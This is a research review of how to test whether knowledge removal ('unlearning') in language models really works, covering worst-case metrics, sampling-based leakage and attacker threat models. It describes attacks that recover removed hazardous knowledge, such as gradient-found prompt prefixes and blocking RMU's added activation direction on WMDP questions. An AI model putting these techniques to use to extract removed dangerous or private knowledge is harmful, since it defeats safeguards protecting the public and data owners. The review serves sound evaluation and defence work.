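# Resistance to adversarial elicitation as a test of knowledge removal in language models

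## What unlearning does to a language model and why a passed test can mislead

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge, while keeping its other abilities unchanged. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, this might be a private person's address, the text of a copyrighted novel, or facts that would help someone make a weapon. Retraining from scratch without that material would be the clean solution, but it costs far too much for a modern model. So developers adjust the finished model, and then somebody has to check whether the adjustment worked.

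Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the altered model about the unwanted material and counting the right answers. A low count is weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because a model can get a question wrong while still holding the answer. Researchers have therefore turned to a harder standard, resistance to adversarial elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to reveal knowledge it already holds. It is adversarial when the person doing it tries to defeat the unlearning by rewording or translating the question, searching automatically for a prompt that works, or reading the model's internal numbers. If all these attempts fail to recover the knowledge, that is much stronger evidence that it is gone, though not proof.

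### From a prompt to the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the string and runs the model again.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out the computation in order. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step (also called an MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of overwriting it:

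h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is what attention added, and f_l is what the feed-forward step added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its values are activations, which the model computes again for every prompt. The weights are the numbers inside the attention and feed-forward steps. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model.

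After the last layer, L, the model rescales the vector (LN below), multiplies it by a matrix W_U to get one score per vocabulary token, and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

p(next token) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L))

That formula uses only the final state of the stream, so an answer can be present in the middle layers and never appear in the output if later layers push the stream towards something else.

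### Why nobody can simply delete a fact

Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, is located in, France). A database would keep that triple in a row, which an administrator could delete. A language model has no such row to delete, because training on billions of sentences adjusts the same weights over and over. The weights that help produce "France" therefore also help produce many other outputs.

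*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) traced a model's knowledge of 100 real-world entities and found that disabling feed-forward components harmed recall more than disabling attention. But feed-forward layers run through the whole depth of the model and contain a large part of its weights, so this finding still leaves much of the model to search for that knowledge.

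*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows that changing a model's answer does not require changing the place where causal tracing finds the fact. The researchers used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's vectors so that the model lost the answer, then pasted clean activations back in at one place and measured how far the right answer's probability recovered. They then overwrote the facts at various layers. Edits did not work best where tracing had located the fact. At every layer they tried except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the possible gain in the new answer's probability. Once they accounted for the choice of layer, tracing explained a further 0.1 per cent of the variation in success.

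### The main families of methods

Nearly every method starts from two collections of text, a forget set with examples of what should be removed and a retain set with examples of what should stay. Most methods then adjust the weights to lower the sum of two penalties, one for still reproducing the forget set and one for getting worse on the retain set. The ideal result is a model indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that exact unlearning requires the whole distribution of possible trained models to match that of models trained without the forget set, so agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. They also note that a convenient forget set can leave out some of the documents from which the model learned the fact to be removed.

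Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the forget set, whereas ordinary training raises the probability of the training text. The method has no built-in stopping point, because a probability can always get closer to zero, and the model's general ability can collapse in the process.

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) modifies gradient ascent so that each forget-set example affects the weights less as its answer becomes less likely. Let r be the probability of the answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original. The formula in *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), simplifies to a loss of (2/β)·log(1 + r^β), where β is a setting the developer chooses. Differentiating this loss shows that each example's gradient is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times what it would be under gradient ascent. This multiplier is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and approaches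 zero as r does. With β at 1, it is about 0.18 for an answer that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability.

Representation methods work on activations instead of output probabilities. The best known is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It changes the model's weights to push the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector on forget-set text, while keeping them roughly the same on retain-set text.

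Rohit Gandikota and colleagues proposed Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) in 2024. It compares the model's predictions under two prompts, one that presents the writer as an expert on the topic and one that presents the writer as a novice, and trains the model towards the text it predicts for a novice. A separate training term keeps the output fluent.

ROME edits a single fact. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes the two-stage procedure that ROME and related methods use: find the feed-forward layers and subject tokens that seem to carry the association, then alter the weights there. ROME makes a small, mathematically simple change (a rank-one update) to one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a new object for the same subject and relation. It was built to replace facts, so a new answer does not show whether the model still stores the old one.

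Nobody can say for certain whether these methods change the weights that hold natural facts, so Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted facts in known locations. They trained models on the details of made-up people and let each group of profiles change only a preselected 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Then they ran existing unlearning methods and scored how well the resulting changes picked out the planted weights, where 1 means perfect targeting and 0.5 means none. On email addresses in the smaller of two models, the best existing method, a variant of NPO called SimNPO, scored 0.515. A comparison method that was given the true locations scored 0.915, but SimNPO nearly matched its forgetting score. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary memories may not be as neatly confined as these artificial ones. Still, the experiment shows that a method can remove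 information from a model's answers while barely targeting the weights that hold it, a difference that output tests don't measure.

### Three common test beds

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to remove J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter books from an existing language model, producing the "Who's Harry Potter" model. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes their method. They fine-tuned (trained further) a second model on the books to identify expressions peculiar to them, replaced those expressions with generic ones, and fine-tuned the original model on the substitutes. The ordinary test consists of questions about Harry Potter, including rephrased and harder versions, and general language tasks to check for damage. Later analyses found traces of the books in the model.

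TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids the problem of not knowing where a model learned something. Its creators invented a set of authors, trained a model on questions and answers about them, and set the task of making it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of that material. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical question, which asks for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on a given date. The model gives the name before unlearning, but afterwards replies that the name is not mentioned.

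TOFU's main forgetting score is a p-value from a statistical comparison between the unlearned model and a reference model. A high value is good because it means the comparison found no clear difference. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes the reference as a model never trained on the forget set. Lizzo and Heck describe it as the original model, which cannot be right, because a high value would then mean that nothing had changed.

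WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Developers hope that unlearning will lower accuracy to about that level without lowering it on a general exam such as MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. The questions test whether a model can pick the right answer from a list, which doesn't establish whether it could help someone do harm.

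### Removed, suppressed or damaged

Suppose a model learned in training that the ferry at Orrin Bay, an invented village, is called the *Marigold*. A developer uses unlearning to remove this fact, and when a tester then asks for the ferry's name, the model gets it wrong. The wrong answer has at least three possible explanations.

The knowledge may be gone, so that nothing in the weights favours "Marigold" over any other name for a boat. It may be suppressed, so that the weights still link the ferry to its name but the altered model avoids giving it when the question is asked in its familiar form. Or the model may be too damaged to answer questions about ferries, or about anything. More questions help to tell these cases apart, roughly as follows.

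| State of the model | "What is the Orrin Bay ferry called?" | The same question, put differently | "What is a ferry for?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge removed | Wrong | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses | Right |
| Knowledge suppressed | Wrong | Sometimes right | Right |
| Model damaged | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong or garbled |

On a multiple-choice test, all three can score near 25 per cent. A broken model that always picks option A will get that score if the correct letters are evenly spread. A model can also be damaged and still retain the knowledge, because it may hold the name somewhere in its activations but be unable to produce a sentence with it.

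*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) provides good evidence of suppression on the TOFU benchmark. The testers gave the unlearned model the standard wording of an answer with only the key name left out, and asked it to fill in the name. It gave the right name about 90 per cent of the time, which suggests that the unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence around the fact rather than the fact itself.

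Ren and colleagues describe a different sign, found in the activations of a model unlearned by gradient ascent. Its activations on forgotten authors form a cluster far from those on retained authors and those on authors it never saw. If the model had forgotten the first group, its activations on them should resemble those on unseen authors, so it evidently still tells the two groups apart. Putting a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary question also makes the model answer the ordinary question badly, which testers miss if they only ask the two separately.

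Unlearning can also damage a model's other abilities. *MUSE*, a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, tested eight popular algorithms in six ways. Most reduced the models' recall of the material to some extent, but they often degraded general ability too. In Lizzo and Heck's comparison on TOFU, NPO passed the forgetting test at all three sizes of forget set, but the model's general usefulness dropped sharply as the set grew. *Behemoth* (2026), which used models trained on simple synthetic facts, found it hard to make a model forget an entire relationship without severely harming its quality.

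### How testers check in 2026

Routine testing still relies on ordinary questions. A developer applies unlearning to a model, compares the result with a few baseline methods, and reports how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones or how much probability it assigns to the correct text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey from July, lists the Harry Potter, TOFU and WMDP tests as including no attacks.

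The research literature contains many attacks that recover supposedly unlearned knowledge. Xu and colleagues, whose survey runs to late August 2026, cite recovery by prompting, repeated sampling, reading activations, brief retraining, and even compressing the model's weights. They want results reported across several dimensions because a single score hides too much. In one matched comparison on TOFU, SimNPO beat RMU on a combined measure of memorisation, privacy and usefulness, although RMU suppressed the memorised material more strongly. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) regard the simple metrics as useful for tracking progress but unsuitable for real situations where safety depends on the unlearning.

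Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as removal. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed. It therefore classes RMU and NPO as erasure, while accepting that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge they removed. The TOFU experiment with supplied wording casts some doubt on this generous classification because it also left the weights unchanged, though a result on one model and forget set may not apply to others.

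*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) sets a much stricter standard, under which the knowledge must be unrecoverable from the hidden activations as well as from the output. It argues mathematically that the final stage of a model can become insensitive to a fact, so the output looks clean, while the amount of information in the earlier layers depends only on those layers and stays above zero. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* requires equivalence to retraining without the forget set, and finds no existing method that reliably achieves it. Papers that agree on how an RMU model behaves can therefore differ on whether it has forgotten the knowledge or only stopped outputting it.

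## Stating the criterion: average-case and worst-case forgetting

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "forgotten", which covers two claims. Average-case forgetting means the model rarely gives the answer when people ask in ordinary ways. Worst-case forgetting means even the best attack the tester allows rarely extracts the answer. A model can easily meet the first standard and fail the second.

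### The two standards in symbols

Suppose a tester has n questions about the forget set, and let s(M, q_i) be the probability that model M answers question i correctly. The model's mean recall is

R(M) = (1/n) · Σ s(M, q_i)

The model meets the average-case standard if R(M) is no higher than some tolerance τ.

Now let a stand for an attack, meaning any procedure for getting an answer out of the model, such as translating the question or reading the activations. Let s(M, a, q_i) be the probability that this attack produces the right answer. If A is the class of attacks the tester allows, worst-case recall is

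W(M, A) = max over a in A of (1/n) · Σ s(M, a, q_i)

and the model meets the worst-case standard if W(M, A) is no higher than τ.

Suppose the tester has a hundred questions about Orrin Bay and its ferry. The unlearned model gets 2 per cent right in English, 6 per cent in Welsh, and 55 per cent when the tester asks for a short story set in the village. Then R is 2 per cent and W is 55 per cent. The three results average 21 per cent, but that isn't any attacker's success rate, because anyone who knew that asking for a short story worked would do it every time.

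Adding an attack to the class can raise W but never lower it. A model that fails against one class therefore fails against every larger class that includes it, but passing against the smaller class does not guarantee passing against the larger one.

The formula uses one attack for the whole set of questions. Some researchers instead use the best attack for each question. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a second language model to evolve a new prompt for each one. The result is always at least as high as W, and it can be much higher by chance.

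### Class, effort and tolerance

The statement "this model has forgotten the ferry" has a definite meaning only for a given A and τ. If A contains every possible prompt, no working model can pass, because one of those prompts includes the answer and an instruction to repeat it. W equals R if A contains only the plain question.

Published tests fall at very different points between these extremes. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) deliberately assumes a very weak attacker, who can ask simple questions in various formats but cannot use an optimiser or tamper with the wording. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) allows attackers to download the weights and retrain them, but only with up to 400 samples and 150 training steps. Because the two tests assume such different attackers, passing each one supports a separate claim.

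The attacker's effort matters as much as the type of attack. Rybak and colleagues tested models on 400 TOFU questions and counted a question as leaked if any attempt revealed the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions leaked for two of the unlearning methods.

| What the tester did for each question | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Asked it once | 4.75 | 2.00 |
| Sampled 10 answers | 7.25 | 18.50 |
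| Sampled 1,000 answers | 18.75 | 45.25 |
| Searched through up to 4,220 prompts | 36.25 | 60.00 |

SimNPO looks like the better method when testers get one attempt, but looks much worse when they get ten. Both rankings are valid because they measure resistance to different amounts of effort, so a paper that reports only one should state how many attempts its testers made.

The tolerable leak rate depends on the information removed. Few people would mind a 5 per cent leak of Harry Potter trivia, but the same rate would be a disaster for bank passwords. A complete claim might read, "with plain questions in ten named languages and up to 100 sampled answers to each, recall stays below 3 per cent."

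### Allowing the attacker several guesses

One way to write effort into the criterion is to count guesses. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, let an attack return a list of B candidate answers and count it as successful if the right one is on the list:

AttackSuccess@B(M) = (1/N) · Σ 1[y_i ∈ C_i]

Here y_i is the right answer to question i, C_i is the list of B candidates, and 1[…] equals 1 when the answer is on the list and 0 otherwise. Earlier work mostly set B to 1. The best attacks tested on an edited model succeeded 18 per cent of the time with one candidate and 38 per cent with twenty.

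They give three reasons for allowing more than one guess:

- **Password attempts.** The attacker doesn't know the answer but can check candidates, as a thief can by trying to log in.
- **Parallel pursuit.** The attacker can act on every candidate at once. Somebody who wants to harass a person can write to all the email addresses on the list without knowing which is right.
- **Verification by the data owner.** The person testing the model already knows the answer and wants it kept private. Someone who had asked a company to delete a work address would hardly be satisfied if the model reliably produced it among ten others.

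These reasons also suggest how to choose B. For password attempts, it should be the number of tries before the account locks, and for harassment it could be in the hundreds. The metric doesn't account for how easy the answer is to guess. If the question is which European country a town is in, twenty different guesses cover roughly two-fifths of the possibilities, so a model that knows nothing about the town will score well.

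### One successful method is enough

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) give a criterion with no set number of guesses. They consider unlearning to have failed if at least one method recovers significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or by retraining them on data that has little or no mutual information with the target knowledge. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. A book of soup recipes reveals practically nothing about the name of the Orrin Bay ferry, so if training on the recipes makes the model say "Marigold", the name must already have been in the weights.

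Leaving the weights unchanged serves the same purpose, since the attack should then only be able to find knowledge already in the model. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, dispute this for attacks that optimise a long prompt, because the prompt itself may supply the answers.

RMU's developers assumed an attacker who could only send inputs and read outputs. This criterion also allows attacks that inspect and alter the model's internals. Łucki and colleagues, who use such attacks, argue that unlearning is supposed to remove information from the weights, and that testing outputs alone can't show that it has. Anyone who downloads an open model has the same access to its internals.

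But the criterion sets no limit on effort and no threshold for "significant". This matters little when accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rises from 30 to 62 per cent, as it did for RMU after retraining on ten unrelated examples, but it would matter a great deal if accuracy rose only to 34.

### What repeated sampling brings out

Many tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the same question gets the same answer every time. Most deployed chatbots instead draw each token at random according to its probability, so their answers vary.

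Suppose the unlearned model names the *Marigold* in 5 per cent of sampled answers. A greedy test will probably miss this entirely. If p is the chance of a leak in one sample, the chance of at least one leak in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.05 and k at 20, this probability is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. It reaches 90 per cent after 45 samples. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to define when a training text is extractable. A text is extractable for a given n and p if the probability that n tries produce it at least once is p or more.

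An example from a study of ordinary models, not unlearned ones, shows why greedy decoding can miss memorized text. The researchers gave the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model the first 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether it would produce the next 50. The model's top choice matched the text for the first 36 tokens. At the next position the correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and never returned to the text. Random sampling produced the whole passage 16.2 per cent of the time, about once in six tries.

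*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2025) found the same pattern in unlearned models. Once sampling produces the first sensitive token, the model often completes the rest with high confidence. The decoding settings are therefore part of the attack. One of them, top-p, discards all but the most likely tokens. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with the number of samples, k, when top-p was strict, but it rose with every increase in k when top-p was relaxed.

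Their score, leak@k, is the expected value of the most revealing answer among k samples. To estimate it they draw a larger number n, 200 in their experiments. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, and c of the n leak, the estimate is

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that a random group of k answers from the pool includes at least one leak. If 10 of 200 answers leak, it gives 66 per cent for k = 20, close to the 64 per cent above. Using the whole pool makes the estimate steadier than drawing just k answers and recording the worst.

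In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) ask how much leakage a set of samples can rule out. They use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard upper limit on an unknown probability. When none of n samples leaks, the bound equals 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of being wrong. With α at 0.05, 20 samples without a leak rule out only a leak rate above 14 per cent. With 100 samples, the limit falls to 3 per cent, and with 1,024 it falls to 0.3 per cent.

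Under greedy decoding, the unlearning in the "Who's Harry Potter" model appeared to have worked, but the upper bound on leakage was above 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. The bound does not estimate how often the model leaks, and its value depends partly on the number of samples.

### When a hit is only luck

More attempts also give a model that lacks the knowledge more chances to be right by accident. For example, a test might use four-option questions and count a question as leaked if any of five independent attacks elicits the right letter. A model that guesses at random every time gets all five wrong with probability 0.75^5, or 24 per cent, so it would appear to leak 76 per cent of the questions. With sixteen attacks, the figure is 99 per cent.

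A simple correction assumes that the model answers correctly whenever it knows the answer and guesses independently on the rest. If g is the hit rate from guessing, the share of answers the model knows is (observed − g)/(1 − g). An observed leak rate of 80 per cent over five attacks would then mean that it knows about 16 per cent.

Choosing one attack for the whole set of questions, as in the formula for W, mostly avoids the problem. On the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, five rounds of random guessing would each score close to 25 per cent, and the best of the five would average about 26 per cent.

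The simple correction assumes independent guesses, which real models don't make. A model that always picks option A gets 25 per cent of the questions right however many attempts it has. Rybak and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 100 WMDP biology questions, enough for an independent guesser to get practically all of them right at least once. Two of the six unlearned models scored only 24 and 26 per cent, while one trained to say "I don't know" reached 66 per cent.

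It is safer to run the same attacks on a model that never had the knowledge, as a control, and count how often they "succeed". The main WMDP results in *REBEL* lack this control. The prompt search raised the "I don't know" model's score to 93 per cent, but some unknown part of that is luck. Another part may come from prompts that steer the model towards the correct answer, because the model that writes them is given that answer.

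In Reisizadeh and colleagues' WMDP results, RMU's multiple-choice score rose with the number of samples, but guessing would produce the same rise. The same trend in free-form answers is better evidence of retained knowledge, because those answers are much harder to guess. NPO's score stayed at 26 per cent throughout, but its free-form answers were gibberish. A damaged model can also pass a worst-case test, so the test needs an accompanying check of general ability.

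### Arguments against the worst-case standard

One objection is that no test can prove a worst-case claim. The highest recall that any tested attack achieves is only a lower bound on W, and someone may later find a stronger attack. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) argues that weak attacks have already given people a false sense of the privacy that unlearning methods provide. The paper studies membership inference, where an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data.

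The complaint is correct, but it isn't a reason to prefer the average-case standard, which doesn't cover attackers at all. Testers should therefore report a pass as "these attacks failed" and name the attacks. If the class of attacks is small, such as ten fixed translations, they can run every attack in it. For a single fixed prompt, they can use the bound from Scholten and colleagues, who acknowledge that it doesn't extend to every possible input.

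For larger classes of attacks, the value of a pass depends on how hard the testers tried, and especially on whether they designed attacks for the method they were testing. RMU withstood a standard automatic prompt search, but when Łucki and colleagues adapted that search to the way RMU works, they recovered much of the knowledge.

Another objection is that a target of zero leakage makes no sense, because a model that doesn't know an answer can still guess it or infer it from other things it knows. The best evidence for this comes from Reisizadeh and colleagues' own TOFU results. There, another model judges whether an answer implies the correct one, and a score of 0 means no leakage.

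| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE, their own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The model that never saw the forget set "leaks" 0.622 of it in 128 samples. In another example, based on a news article, a model retrained without the article still produced a bus route's new number, 669, within 64 samples. The question gave the old number, 666, so this was probably a lucky guess.

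Reisizadeh and colleagues present their findings as evidence that almost all existing methods fail to forget. NPO does leak more than the never-trained model, but BLUR-NPO leaks less. They count RULE's near-zero score as a success, but a model that had never learned the material would score much higher. A model might score that low by refusing to answer or by talking about something else. It might also avoid the right answer specifically, which would require it to retain some trace of that answer.

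For deciding whether knowledge has gone, then, the better target is the reference model, the one never trained on the forget set:

W(M, A) − W(M_ref, A) ≤ τ

Evaluators must run the same attacks on both models, because an attack can itself help a model guess correctly. Feng and colleagues took a model released before TOFU existed and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors improved, although its training data contained nothing about them.

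Guessing matters less when the answer is long, because a model is very unlikely to guess a long passage word for word. The reference score for such passages is therefore close to zero. Hayes and colleagues tested whether a model would reproduce 50-token passages from emails outside its training data. In their most permissive setting, it reproduced under 1 per cent of them, even after a very large number of tries, compared with over 5 per cent for emails it had trained on.

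*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies the reference standard to models whose developers can switch off a component associated with particular training material. The researchers searched for the shortest prompts that would make the model reproduce text from the Harry Potter books. With the component off, the model resisted the search about as well as one retrained without the books.

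Few developers can make that comparison, because retraining is expensive. Matching the reference also doesn't always protect the removed data. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack on models retrained without the data, which are reference models by definition. An attacker who also has the earlier version can use the differences between the two models to extract the removed text.

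*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still produce something that looks like Spiderman, because models generalise beyond their training data. Similarly, a dangerous answer is just as dangerous if a model trained without the relevant data would have worked it out too. The reference model is therefore the right standard for forgetting, but safety may need an absolute limit on dangerous answers.

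Bogen and colleagues also give the best reasons to think the worst-case standard is too strict. They expect suppression of outputs always to be imperfect and want policymakers to think in terms of reasonable best efforts. They also point out that a request under European data protection law to delete someone's training data may have nothing to do with what the model outputs about that person. Meeting a strict standard can also damage the model's other knowledge. Patil and colleagues define the developer's goal as minimizing attack success plus a weighted penalty for this damage, and they leave the weight to a cost-benefit analysis for each use.

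Hayes and colleagues show that a stricter-looking number can overstate the danger. For one Pythia model, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of the test emails. When they used random sampling and required near-certain extraction, they needed more than 169 tries per email to approach that rate. They suggest setting the tolerated number of tries above the number an attacker could likely make, and note that a company can cap an attacker's tries by limiting queries.

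This is a good reason to choose A and τ to suit the use, but not to go back to average recall. A company that hosts its model and limits queries can reasonably test against a patient user with a few hundred attempts. A developer who publishes the weights cannot limit how they are used, and should assume that attackers will read and retrain them. The choice hardly matters for many current methods. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* found that they struggle even against its very weak attacker, who only asks simple questions in different formats.

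## Choosing how much access the attacker has

A hosted model and one with published weights face very different attackers, so testers have to decide which attacker to imitate before they run any tests. Security researchers call a description of the attacker a threat model. For unlearning, it mainly covers what the attacker can see and change in the model, but the attacker's prior knowledge and resources matter too.

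### Levels of access

Papers usually describe the attacker's access in a word or two. A black-box attacker can send inputs and read outputs, a white-box attacker can also access the model's internals, and "grey-box" covers anything in between. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that the right method and the right test depend entirely on which of these attackers a deployment must resist.

Researchers don't use the terms "black-box" and "grey-box" consistently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, describe users who can see output probabilities as grey-box. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, call the same access black-box. *BLADE* (2026), which presents a new unlearning method, lists GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) among its black-box attacks,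 even though GCG relies on gradients, which people using a hosted chatbot can't see. GCG searches automatically for text that makes a model answer, and the gradients show how a small change to the input would change the output.

It is clearer to list what the attacker can actually do. In the table, a pass covers only the attacks that the testers tried.

| Access | Who has it in practice | Tests it allows | What a pass supports |
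|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Ordinary chatbot users | Rewording, translation, repeated sampling | These prompts did not bring out the answer |
| Output probabilities | Customers of programming interfaces (APIs) that return them | Comparing the probabilities of possible answers, even when the model refuses | The model did not favour the right answer, even silently |
| Fine-tuning interface | Customers who can upload training data | Brief retraining on unrelated text, followed by questions | Customising the model in these ways did not restore the knowledge |
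| Reading activations | The developer, invited auditors, anyone with the weights | Decoding the middle layers, or training a small classifier (a probe) to find answers there | These tools found no answer inside the model |
| Gradients | The same people | Automatic prompt search | The search found no working prompt within its budget |
| Changing activations | The same people | Blocking a signal that the unlearning added | These interventions did not restore the knowledge |
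| Full weights | Anyone who downloads an open model or steals a closed one | All of the above, plus unrestricted retraining, pruning and compression | The knowledge stayed inaccessible up to a stated amount of retraining |

Only access to the full weights includes every other kind of access in the table. The other rows are not strictly ordered. For example, a customer with a fine-tuning interface can change the weights without seeing them, while an auditor might be able to read activations but not change anything.

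How much each step reveals also varies. Jang and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to a model unlearned with RMU, and only 40 per cent of its replies were a usable letter. A tester who can see probabilities can always get an answer by taking the most probable of the four letters. For most of the methods Jang and colleagues tried, however, scoring by replies and scoring by probabilities gave similar results.

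Finding an attack can take more access than using it. Łucki and colleagues used gradients to find a passage of text that weakens the unlearning when placed before a WMDP question. They tuned it on six questions, and it raised accuracy across the biology benchmark. Once somebody has found such a passage, anyone can paste it into a chatbot that runs the same model. So if a model's weights have leaked, the company that hosts it can't ignore the gradient row.

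### What the attacker knows and can spend

Two attackers with the same access may still differ in whether they know the forget set. Someone who knows that a developer removed facts about Orrin Bay can aim every prompt at the village. Jang and colleagues give their attacker neither the training data nor the weights, but assume the attacker knows what was removed. That assumption seems reasonable for hazardous knowledge, since a developer has little reason to hide that it removed some.

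Giving the attacker the forget-set documents is a much stronger assumption. BLADE resisted rewording, jailbreak prompts, GCG and membership inference well on TOFU, but its performance degraded once the attacker could fine-tune the model on the original forget data. For private data, an attacker with those documents already has the secret, so this tests how quickly the knowledge returns rather than whether it leaks. The attack is more realistic for weapons knowledge, because someone who has the papers may still want a model that can explain them.

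The attacker may also have the original model. Łucki and colleagues assume that the attacker has it or can make an equivalent by fine-tuning the protection away. One of their attacks compares the activations of the original and unlearned models, finds the direction that unlearning added, and blocks it. Against RMU, this raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 65 per cent, compared with 55 per cent at best when they estimated the direction from the unlearned model alone. Against NPO, they did slightly better without the original, reaching 49 per cent instead of 46. It is therefore worth stating whether the attacker has the original model, although the attack doesn't depend on it.

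This attacker would be a rather odd thief, because anyone with the original model could just ask it the question. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about privacy in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, where they note that unlearning may be moot if the developer has already published the original weights. But an auditor working with the developer would have both versions. Li and colleagues propose keeping both in service and reserving the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. The provider would then have to verify who its customers are, and anyone who got past that check would not need to attack the unlearned version.

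An evaluation also needs to limit the attacker's computing power. In an early version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues ran GCG against an unlearned model for 2,500 steps, or over seven hours on one high-end chip, without success. We can infer little from this about an attacker with a thousand chips or a better search method. When the attacker has full access to the weights, a limit is unavoidable, because with enough data and computing power they can teach a model almost anything. Łucki and colleagues accept this, but they object to knowledge that returns after a handful of examples.

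### Four published choices

The WMDP paper, two studies of prompt and activation attacks, and the white-box study set these terms quite differently.

| Study | Access | Knowledge of the forget set | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Text and probabilities; fine-tuning only before the provider unlearns | Not specified | Approved users only |
| Patil and colleagues | Either sampled text, or weights and activations | Knows the question, and the answer only if the attacker is the data owner or a regulator | Not assumed |
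| Jang and colleagues | Text and probabilities | Knows the topic | No |
| Łucki and colleagues | Weights and activations, which the attacker may change | Has the forget set for some attacks | Yes |

Patil and colleagues chose their two levels to match the two common ways of releasing a model, through an API or as a download. Their results support testing both. The 38 per cent success rate with twenty guesses came from the white-box attack, while the black-box attack reached 29 per cent. Training the model to resist the white-box attack cut that attack's success rate to 2.4 per cent, but their defences did worse against attacks they hadn't been designed for, including simple rewording. Someone with full access to a model should therefore still run the text-only tests.

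### Are white-box tests fair to a hosted model?

In the WMDP paper's threat model, an attacker may fine-tune the model on harmful data through the provider's interface, but the provider then applies unlearning before serving the result. The attacker can therefore prompt the unlearned model but not retrain it. This defence no longer applies if the provider unlearns the model before customers fine-tune it, so two companies that both offer fine-tuning can face different threats.

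Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, went well outside this threat model. They blocked the direction that RMU adds to the activations and recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the comments, one of the WMDP authors replied that their paper examined only probing and GCG because it had mostly considered API fine-tuning. The commenter welcomed the wider test and wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal. Arditi agreed that the paper had been clear about its threat model. He compared refusal to a classifier in front of the model, which a trick can bypass, and said that unlearning should interfere with the capability itself. A later comment from the WMDP side added that the original paper had acknowledged white-box attacks and included experiments demonstrating them.

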